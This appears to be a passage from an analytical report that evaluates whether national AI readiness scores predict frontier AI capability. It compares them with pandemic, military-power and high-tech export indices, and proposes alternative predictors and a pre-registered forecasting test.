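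The disagreement is largely about timing. An eight-month lead matters little if armed forces need five years to use a new model, but it could matter a great deal in cyberspace, where the leading country could use its model to find and fix flaws before a rival's model was good enough to exploit them. Ding's theory could still be right about economic growth over 30 years even if a frontier lead proved decisive in a crisis next year.

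A country can spread AI widely without building it as long as foreign suppliers remain willing to sell access to their models. Chatham House reports growing concern, even among American allies, about a US law that lets the authorities demand data from American cloud companies wherever they store it. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues add that a few countries control the most advanced chips and the tools for making them, and can cut off others. A country that follows Ding's advice with imported AI could become more productive but also easier to pressure.

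## How have similar scores fared in other fields?

Composite scores in other fields have a mixed record as forecasts. An index of pandemic preparedness seemed to fail badly in the first months of COVID-19, but looked more useful once researchers counted deaths more accurately. The standard index of military power barely helps predict who will win a dispute. An index of technological competitiveness ranked most countries fairly well 14 years ahead but did not predict China's rise, and a forecast of no change did slightly better.

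### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19. Its publishers, which included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9.

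Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared index scores with pandemic results in 36 OECD countries up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The rank correlation with the index was -0.41, so countries with higher scores tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, although it was joint 35th in the world on the index.

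This performance measure was also a composite, and some of its indicators were poor. South Korea and Japan ranked near the bottom for testing, although they had the fewest cases per million and so needed fewer tests. The British recovery rate of 0.45% must reflect missing records, and New Zealand's rate of 124% is impossible. But these faults did not produce the result, because deaths per million alone, taken from the same tables, give a correlation of -0.40.

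*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) tested the index alongside a World Health Organization assessment in which outside experts review a country's defences against disease. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other but only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths per million, and countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. Close agreement between two indices, like that between the Oxford and IMF readiness scores, therefore doesn't show that either predicts outcomes.

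*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that most published studies found that the Global Health Security Index failed to predict how well countries would fare in the COVID-19 pandemic, its first real test.

### How the choice of outcome changed the verdict

The correlation between European countries' health security scores and their COVID-19 death rates reversed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two at different dates for major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was -0.55. The scores had not changed, but later waves had hit several central and eastern European countries that largely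 escaped the first one.

Deaths were also hard to compare between countries in the early studies. Rich countries, which tend to score high, have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people. Rich countries also record a larger share of their deaths.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. In Country A, 20% of people are over 65. The disease kills 10,000 per million of them and 500 per million younger people. In Country B, only 5% are over 65, and the disease kills 15,000 per million of them and 800 per million younger people. Country B does worse in both age groups, but its overall death rate is lower:

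- Country A: 0.20 × 10,000 + 0.80 × 500 = 2,400 deaths per million
- Country B: 0.05 × 15,000 + 0.95 × 800 = 1,510 deaths per million

If Country B records only half of its deaths, its official death rate falls to 755, less than a third of Country A's. If we count every death and give both countries the same age structure, with 10% of people over 65, Country A has the lower rate, at 1,450 compared with 2,220 for Country B.

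*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) made both corrections with real data. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first reported case changed with each 10% increase in the index, holding national income constant. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Deaths counted | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
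| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After the corrections, a 3% increase in deaths becomes a 10% decrease. The evidence for that decrease is borderline because the interval just reaches 1.00. The evidence was stronger 100 days after the first case, when the ratio was 0.84. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) also found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores after adjusting for age and under-reporting. Ledesma's co-author Jennifer Nuzzo had helped lead the work on the index, so an independent test would carry more weight.

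Better surveillance can make a well-prepared country look worse because it detects deaths that other countries miss. The 2024 study also included income, and its results suggest that the health index adds a little information beyond income. Nobody has made that comparison for a complete AI readiness score.

The modest correlation that the favourable studies found across many countries is compatible with a very large error about the United States, which the index ranked first. The United States reported more than a million deaths and had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. The index had also ranked it first for early detection, with 98.2 points, yet faulty test kits delayed American testing in the crucial first weeks.

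Researchers can also make the index look more predictive than it was by using an edition published after some of the outcomes. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) compares deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the index's 2021 edition, which came out in December 2021 and so could not have predicted deaths in the first two years.

### Military power

Political scientists have used the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, for decades to measure how powerful countries are. A country's score is the unweighted average of its shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population.

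Three of CINC's six indicators depend heavily on population, which favours large, poor countries. A country with 20% of the world's population, 15% of its city dwellers and 20% of its soldiers, but only 5% of its military spending, steel production and energy use, would score 11.7%. A richer country with 2% of the population, 4% of the city dwellers and 3% of the soldiers, but 15% of the military spending and steel production and 12% of the energy use, would score only 8.5%. For 2007, CINC gave China about 0.20 and the United States about 0.14, though few analysts thought China was the stronger military power.

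Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that such measures are misleading because they count gross resources. A country must feed, police and defend its own people before it can use what is left against a rival. Beckley therefore proposes measuring net resources, with a simple approximation:

*net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person*

According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, the idea of combining total and per-person GDP comes from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The formula multiplies the two, which gives GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher.

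Beckley's example is the nineteenth-century Opium Wars. China lost to Britain despite having more than twice Britain's GDP and defence budget, and an army of 800,000 against the 7,000 troops Britain sent. If China had twice Britain's GDP and 15 times its population, Britain would have 3.75 times China's net resources (15 ÷ 2²). The formula gets this case right, but Beckley already knew who had won, so the example illustrates his argument but is a weak test of it.

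Beckley's formula would be a poor guide to frontier AI. At 2024 market prices, it gives China about a tenth of the American figure and roughly the same as Germany, which had no model in Microsoft's top 200 in 2025. China's figure rises to about 40% of the American one when prices are adjusted for purchasing power. Beckley did not design the formula for AI, and a government or company can concentrate money and engineers on a few models even when most of the population is far from rich.

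Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested CINC on militarised disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers usually turn the index into a ratio between the two sides:

*capability ratio = CINC of country A ÷ (CINC of country A + CINC of country B)*

Carroll and Kenkel found the CINC ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting dispute outcomes. They then trained machine-learning models on past disputes to produce the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which was an order of magnitude better. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* notes that the new score draws on the same data as the old ratio. CINC's components therefore contained useful information that a plain average loses.

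"An order of magnitude better" refers to the improvement over guessing. In a hypothetical case where the old ratio reduced prediction error by 2% and the new score reduced it by 20%, the new score would be ten times better by this measure but would still leave 80% of the error.

The test is also hard for any measure of power. Most militarised disputes end in a stalemate, so a forecaster who always predicts one is often right. Weak countries that expect to lose also tend to give way before a dispute begins. The countries that do enter disputes are therefore more evenly matched than a random pair would be, or their dispute involves something the index doesn't measure, such as an ally or a strong reason to fight. CINC could still capture some of the power that settles disagreements before they become militarised disputes.

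A poor measure can also damage research that uses it for another purpose. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their new score, the conclusion changed. They found that conflict was most likely when the stronger country had the smaller share of the benefits from the existing arrangement. A researcher who uses a national AI score as a stand-in for AI power runs the same risk.

### Forecasting high-technology exports

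The High Tech Indicators come closest to a direct precedent for AI rankings. Alan Porter and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology began them in the 1980s, when, according to Georgia Tech, the question was which country would be the "next Japan". *Prospects for the Future*, a 1995 assessment from the US National Science Foundation, used them to look for Asian economies that could become more important exporters over the next 15 years.

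Porter, Newman and colleagues (2008), in *High Tech Indicators*, describe the method and give the scores for 1993 to 2007. They average four inputs:

- National orientation covers government strategy, entrepreneurship, attitudes to technology and investment risk.
- Socioeconomic infrastructure covers education, the mobility of capital and openness to foreign companies.
- Technological infrastructure covers scientists, computer purchases, research and technical skill.
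- Productive capacity covers electronics production, skilled labour, local suppliers and management.

Much of the information comes from an expert survey that had about 12 usable responses per country in 2007. The outcome, technological standing, is the average of high-technology exports, electronics exports and the experts' rating of a country's current production.

For the 28 countries with published scores in both 1993 and 2007, a forecast that every country would keep its 1993 place in technological standing would have done slightly better than one based on the 1993 inputs. The inputs have a rank correlation of 0.75 with standing in 2007, compared with 0.81 for standing in 1993.

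The difference between 0.75 and 0.81 is too small to mean much with 28 countries. The inputs don't improve on the no-change forecast, and once we account for standing in 1993, their partial correlation with standing in 2007 is about -0.05. Countries with strong inputs mostly did well in 2007 because they were already doing well in 1993.

The largest error was for China, which ranked 21st of 28 on the inputs in 1993 and first for standing in 2007. The table shows the seven Asian economies that appear in both the 1995 assessment and the later scores.

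| Economy | Inputs, 1993 | Standing, 1993 | Standing, 2007 | Change in standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 65.3 | 35.8 | 43.4 | +7.6 |
| South Korea | 60.1 | 28.7 | 44.4 | +15.7 |
| Taiwan | 59.0 | 27.0 | 34.5 | +7.5 |
| Malaysia | 56.6 | 24.3 | 32.2 | +7.9 |
| China | 45.1 | 20.7 | 82.8 | +62.1 |
| India | 42.6 | 13.5 | 20.7 | +7.2 |
| Indonesia | 40.5 | 11.0 | 16.1 | +5.1 |

Without China, the correlation with standing in 2007 rises to 0.85 for the inputs and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both predict well when little changes, but a reader looking for the "next Japan" cares most about exceptions like China.

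Changes in China's inputs did not predict the rise in its standing either. Its input score barely moved between 1993 and 1996, from 45.1 to 45.5, and then its standing almost doubled between 1996 and 1999, from 22.5 to 44.2. Some of that jump may come from how exports were counted, because *High Tech Indicators* (Porter, Roessner and colleagues, 2006) warns that separating Chinese exports from Hong Kong's was difficult.

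In *National Technological Competitiveness and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Reeths, Edgar and colleagues (1998) tried to identify future military competitors in Asia. They ranked nine countries by change since about 1990, using four of the High Tech Indicators' measures and growth in national income and military spending. China came first with 26 of a possible 27 points, and Singapore and Thailand tied for second with 18.

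This single success does not show that the technology indicators were responsible. China's national income had grown far more than that of the other eight countries, so anyone who chose the fastest-growing large economy would also have chosen China.

The developers had expected the inputs to predict standing about 15 years later, but wrote in 2006 that the results so far "suggest refining that model". *New High-Technology Exporters* (2008), part of the National Science Foundation's main statistical report, calls the evidence on whether the inputs predict future competitiveness "preliminary and inconclusive".

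### Exports or capability?

The verdict on the High Tech Indicators also depends on the outcome. China's standing of 82.8 in 2007 combined full marks for both export measures with an expert rating of only 48.5:

*(100 + 100 + 48.5) ÷ 3 = 82.8*

The experts ranked China's high-technology production 24th of 33 countries, behind Mexico's and South Africa's. If we use their 2007 ratings as the outcome instead of standing, the correlation with the 1993 inputs rises from 0.75 to 0.87. The inputs then predict the outcome better than 1993 standing does (a correlation of 0.82), and the prediction for China is no longer wrong.

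Neither outcome is clearly the right test. Much of China's export trade in 2007 consisted of assembling imported parts, often in foreign-owned factories, so exports overstated what Chinese companies could design and make themselves. But expert opinion also supplied much of the input score, so it is not an independent test. If experts underrated China in both years, their forecast would agree with their later opinion and both would be wrong. China's export strength also lasted, and the country has been the largest exporter of knowledge- and technology-intensive manufactures since 2008, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2024).

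The High Tech Indicators also offer mixed evidence against policy indicators. In 2007, productive capacity had a correlation of 0.92 with standing in the same year, while national orientation, which includes government strategy, had a correlation of 0.44. Part of that gap arises because productive capacity counts electronics production and standing counts electronics exports. The two were about equally good at forecasting standing 14 years ahead, with rank correlations between 1993 scores and 2007 standing of 0.62 for productive capacity and 0.60 for national orientation.

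This fits Porter and colleagues' view that national orientation works slowly. But it only weakly supports the policy indicators in AI indices, because national orientation also covers entrepreneurship and investment risk, and because experts judged how serious a government's strategy was instead of just recording whether one existed.

### How AI differs

Researchers in the older fields had far more outcomes to work with. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, the standard dataset of militarised disputes contains more than 2,000 cases since 1816, and every country in the High Tech Indicators had exports. But only the United States and China have frontier labs, so there are too few national outcomes to train an index's weights on, as Carroll and Kenkel did.

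AI also changes faster than the data in AI indices. The High Tech Indicators could use two-year-old export figures because they forecast about 15 years ahead. Stanford's rankings come out almost 11 months after the end of the year they cover, which is longer than China's lag behind the frontier. So by the time a ranking appears, the second-placed country may have matched everything the leader could do in the year it covers.

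Governments run armies and make many of the most important decisions in a pandemic, so a national score in those fields at least describes the organisation that has to act. In AI, private companies make most of the decisions that determine who leads, and a single company such as DeepSeek can change its country's position. The High Tech Indicators had a similar problem when foreign-owned factories in China raised the country's exports, although the owners controlled much of the technology.

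AI indices are easier to test in one respect, because independent testers can measure a new model within weeks of its release, whereas epidemiologists needed years to estimate how many people COVID-19 had killed. Publishers of AI indices could therefore compare each edition with the models released over the following year, instead of waiting 14 years to learn whether their inputs had predicted anything.

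## Which measures might predict better?

A country's best current model is probably the best predictor of its frontier capability next year. Computing power also puts the United States ahead of China, but it exaggerates the gap even more than the composite scores do. Nobody has yet compared these simple predictors with the composites in a forecast made before the results were known.

### The best model a country already has

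A forecast of no change was hard to beat for high-technology exports, and it has worked fairly well for AI so far. Microsoft's 2025 table of frontier lags ranked the United States first, China second and South Korea third. The best models on the Intelligence Index in 2026 came from the same countries in the same order. Tortoise's 2024 ranking put Singapore third, and a list of the largest economies would have put Germany there.

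This is only a small success, because picking at random from the other five countries in Microsoft's table would have got third place right one time in five. The table was also a year newer than the Tortoise ranking.

Still, there is good reason to expect a country's past models to predict its later ones, because a country that has just built a strong model must have had enough chips, engineers, data and money in the same place. Forecasters then don't have to guess how much of one makes up for a lack of another. But this method can't identify which countries will build their first strong model.

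### Computing power by country

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what buyers acquired in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, which implies that its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

All other countries together have about 18%. China is therefore second unless one of them has more than half of that 18%, which is unlikely. So computing power ranks the top two correctly, as the Tortoise and Stanford indices do. How well it ranks the rest is less clear. The United Arab Emirates has a lot of computing power but had no model in Microsoft's top 200.

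Computing power does worse at predicting how far China trails the United States. China has about 14% of the American total, while its score on Tortoise's 2024 index is 54% of the American score. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If national totals grew at the same rate, the United States would have had China's current total about 26 months ago.

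Comparing individual data centres leads to a similar result. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so Huawei's site is about 27 months behind the record. China's best models are only about eight months behind the frontier.

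One reason for the mismatch is that most AI chips don't train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A country with a small total stock of chips can therefore compete if it concentrates them in a few labs.

National totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI relies heavily on customs records, which reveal less about resold or smuggled chips. Developers also rent a lot of computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, so a company may train its models on chips it rents in another country.

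Even the world's total AI compute is uncertain. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates it at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China, have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The 12 million may include sites still under construction, which would explain some of the difference.

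### How much computing does one frontier model need?

Another possible predictor is the number of very large training runs in each country. Analysts measure a run's size by its total arithmetic operations, and several laws use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

A count of training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, which is a strong reason to doubt this measure. Outside estimates of the compute used to train these models had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

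backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic also has an interest in the debate, since it wants governments to lower the legal threshold to 10^25. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so the company isn't obviously arguing for its own convenience.

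Many countries could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would complete the run in about 96 days. Those chips would be 0.15% of the world's supply if the total is 20 million.

Large runs will also become common. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A country could have several of those models and still be far from the frontier.

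### What can smaller budgets achieve?

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If everyone has access to the same algorithms, a developer with a smaller budget can match the leader after a delay:

*delay in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)*

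A developer with a third of the leader's training budget would be about seven months behind, one with a seventh 13 months behind, and one with a fiftieth 26 months behind. This helps explain China's position, because an eight-month lag requires about 30% of the leader's budget, and a country with a seventh of the American total could give one or two companies that much.

The formula is probably too optimistic for very small budgets. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with a fiftieth of the budget would get less than the full sixfold gain. Labs also keep some of their best methods secret.

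Even where the formula holds, it describes developers who use algorithms that others discovered. Discovering better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need computing power. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

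Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research effort becomes progress:

*speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45*

If two countries had equal research labour but one had a seventh of the other's computing power, its algorithms would improve about 42% as fast, and it would fall steadily behind unless it could also learn from the leader. China has kept pace since 2023, which suggests that its labs learn a good deal from foreign research and models as well as from their own experiments.

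Computing power for research is therefore a more promising predictor than a country's total computing power or its largest training run, but it is the hardest of the three to observe.

### Where do the leading researchers work?

Research labour has a slightly larger exponent than computing in Tadepalli's formula, so the location of leading researchers could also be a good predictor. The research group MacroPolo counted researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, and the share in China rose from 11% to 28%.

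This shift came before DeepSeek-R1 and was consistent with China's progress, unlike the growing American lead in private investment. But it is a single case, and the count includes many researchers who will never work on a frontier model. It also misses people at companies that have stopped publishing their best work. A better measure would count the people who have led large training runs, though there may be only a few hundred of them and their employers have little reason to identify them.

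The number of human researchers may also become a weaker predictor as AI does more of the research. According to Tadepalli, the nonprofit evaluator METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli estimates that the share is below half after accounting for the company's growing computing budget. Even at the lower estimate, AI could be doing much of the work that a count of researchers is meant to measure.

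### Tracking capability directly

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures frontier capability itself. Its statistical framework, from Ho and colleagues, uses the same idea from educational testing as CAISI's scores. According to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the scale sets GPT-5 at 150 and draws on about 165 models.

Like a national composite, the ECI combines many results into one number. But it includes only tests of what a model can do, so a government can't raise its country's ECI by publishing a strategy. The test results also determine how much each benchmark counts.

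Small gaps on the ECI still need caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, almost seven points wide. Anthropic's models gained about eight points between February and November 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, the uncertainty about one model can equal nearly eight months of progress, as much as China's entire lag, so averages over many models are much safer.

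The ECI measures current capability well, but it forecasts well only if trends continue. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend for two years from that date would have predicted only about 53% of the gain that followed.

Progress may have accelerated again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

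A forecast of a country's lag is less affected by faster progress across the whole field than a forecast of its score, because every country's score rises faster but the lags may barely change. Epoch AI estimated China's average lag since 2023 at seven months. The US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and estimated a lag of about eight months, even though progress had accelerated in between.

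Public models also don't show everything labs can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. An unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5, released in June, and Fable 5.1, released in August. If Chinese labs have no comparable unreleased models, China's true lag is longer than the lag measured from public models.

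Pretraining loss might give an earlier signal. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of the ECI (137 against 149).

Trends in loss can also change suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Comparing countries by loss would require labs to measure it on the same text, but OpenAI measures it on its own private code.

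### Two attempts to tie a score to an outcome

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, built a national measure from exports and checked it against later exports. They used 103 goods that help make or run AI systems, such as chips and the instruments for inspecting them. They counted a country as specialising in a good if the good made up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports.

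The study's main index adds up the goods in which a country specialises and gives more weight to complex ones. Japan came first in 2023, followed by China, Germany, the United States and Taiwan. This order clearly doesn't match frontier capability, and the study doesn't say it does. The weights also make little difference, because the unstandardised index has a correlation of 0.997 with a plain count of the goods.

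A second measure, potential, covers the goods in which a country doesn't yet specialise. It is higher when those goods are complex and closely related to what the country already exports. Moon and colleagues tested whether potential in 2007–2011 was associated with three changes by 2019–2023. They controlled for income, general economic complexity and the starting value of each outcome, which makes this a more demanding test than most AI indices have undergone.

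| Change by 2019–2023 (141 economies) | Coefficient on earlier potential | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-related goods in exports | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| Score on the main index | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Number of AI-related goods in which the country specialises | 16.5 | 0.13 |

A country with 0.1 more potential than a similar country increased the share of AI-related goods in its exports by about 1.6 percentage points more. This result would remain significant after a simple correction for testing three outcomes, since three times its p-value of 0.011 is still below 0.05. The results for the other two outcomes could easily be due to chance.

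Moon and colleagues estimated the link using all 141 economies and held none back to test predictions. They do not claim general validation, and they note that the data omit model performance, software, access to computing power and AI use.

The second attempt chose its weights by fitting them to an outcome. Albous and Anouze (2025), in *From Vision to Validation*, surveyed 203 government employees in the six Gulf Cooperation Council countries. Respondents rated their technical infrastructure, organisational readiness and governance from 1 to 5, and also rated the benefits of AI. The index uses the fitted coefficients as weights, after rescaling them to add up to 1:

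*index = 20 × (0.75 × infrastructure + 0.02 × organisational readiness + 0.23 × governance)*

An agency with ratings of 4, 2 and 3 would score 74.6. If it raised its organisational readiness from 2 to 5, by training its staff and improving its leadership, its score would rise only to 75.8.

Staff and leadership may matter more than the 0.02 weight for organisational readiness suggests. Readiness had a correlation of 0.75 with the benefits of AI, not far below the 0.83 for infrastructure. But readiness and infrastructure also had a correlation of 0.84 with each other, so the model could have attributed most of their shared association with benefits to infrastructure. The 95% interval for the readiness coefficient runs from -0.25 to 0.28. At the top of that range, the weight for readiness would be about 0.24.

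The three ratings explain 70% of the variation in reported benefits, but respondents supplied both the ratings and the outcome on the same questionnaire, so an optimistic employee may give high marks to everything. The study also sorted respondents into two groups by their answers, and the groups matched nationality exactly. All 69 people from Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in one group, and the remaining 134 were in the second. The 203 answers may therefore mostly reflect one difference between two countries and their four neighbours. Validating the index would require comparing it with a separate measure of results, such as how quickly agencies process applications.

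### Why a perfect fit to the past proves little

Fitting weights to results leads to overfitting when there are few countries and many indicators, even if it sounds more scientific than asking a committee to choose the weights. Overfitted weights capture accidents of the data instead of a lasting relationship, as a made-up example with two known countries and three indicators shows.

| Country | Chips | Papers | Laws | Capability |
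|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | 70 | 50 | 10 | Unknown |

An index that is half chips and half papers gives X and Y exactly the right scores, and so does an index of laws alone or any mixture of the two indexes. But the first index predicts a capability of 60 for Z and the second predicts 10, and we can't tell from the known results which is right.

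Microsoft's table gives lags for only seven countries, too few to determine weights for the 42 indicators in Stanford's 2024 release. Unless the indicators nearly duplicate one another, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce all seven lags exactly, at least if some weights can be negative. Ruling out negative weights would narrow the choice but would usually leave many close fits.

Picking the best indicator after the fact is also risky. The infrastructure pillar of Oxford's 2025 index had a rank correlation of 0.79 with frontier capability among the seven countries. A random ordering of seven countries would have a correlation at least that high about 2.4% of the time. With 42 unrelated random indicators, at least one would reach it about 64% of the time.

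AI researchers have nothing like the long record of disputes that Carroll and Kenkel could learn from, so they should choose one or two predictors in advance and judge them on new results.

### A test that could start now

A university or research group could set up a fair test by the end of 2026. It would archive the latest scores from Tortoise, Stanford, Oxford and the IMF, along with estimates of each country's computing power. It would then publish the formulas that turn each score into a forecast, so nobody could adjust them later.

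| Outcome | Measure in 2027 and 2028 | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Average lag over the year of each country's best public model on the ECI | The country's average lag in 2026 |
| Use of AI | Share of working-age people who use it, checked against a second source | The 2026 share, plus income and white-collar jobs |
| Cyber capability | Share of a fixed set of private exercises that each country's best model solves | The share its best model solves in December 2026 |

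The rules would have to settle some cases in advance, such as whether Google DeepMind counts as British and whether a model adapted from a foreign one counts at all. The capability test should cover all 36 countries in Stanford's tool, so that it includes any highly ranked countries that never build a strong model.

Most of those countries have no measurable lag, so the forecasts should also give each one a probability of having a model within 12 months of the frontier. A standard way to score such forecasts is the average squared error, where lower is better:

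*error = average of (forecast probability − result)², where the result is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't*

Suppose seven of the 36 countries qualify at the start and all seven still qualify a year later. The baseline gives each of them a 90% chance and every other country 3%. An index-based forecast also gives the seven 90% each, but gives five highly ranked non-qualifiers 20% each and the remaining 24 countries 1% each.

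| What happens | Baseline error | Index-based error |
|---|---|---|
| No new country qualifies | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| One of the five highly ranked outsiders qualifies | 0.029 | 0.024 |

The index-based forecast beats the no-change forecast only if one of its top-rated countries succeeds. That is the right test, because a useful index should identify newcomers, which the no-change forecast can't do.

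One year of results would show little about whether an index predicts the frontier better than the baseline. If the two were equally good, the index would come closer on at least six of seven independent lags about 6% of the time by chance. The lags also aren't fully independent, because one outstanding American model lengthens all of them at once. The forecasters would need to repeat the test for several years with the same rules. A test of AI use would give an answer much sooner, because Microsoft's latest figures cover 147 economies.
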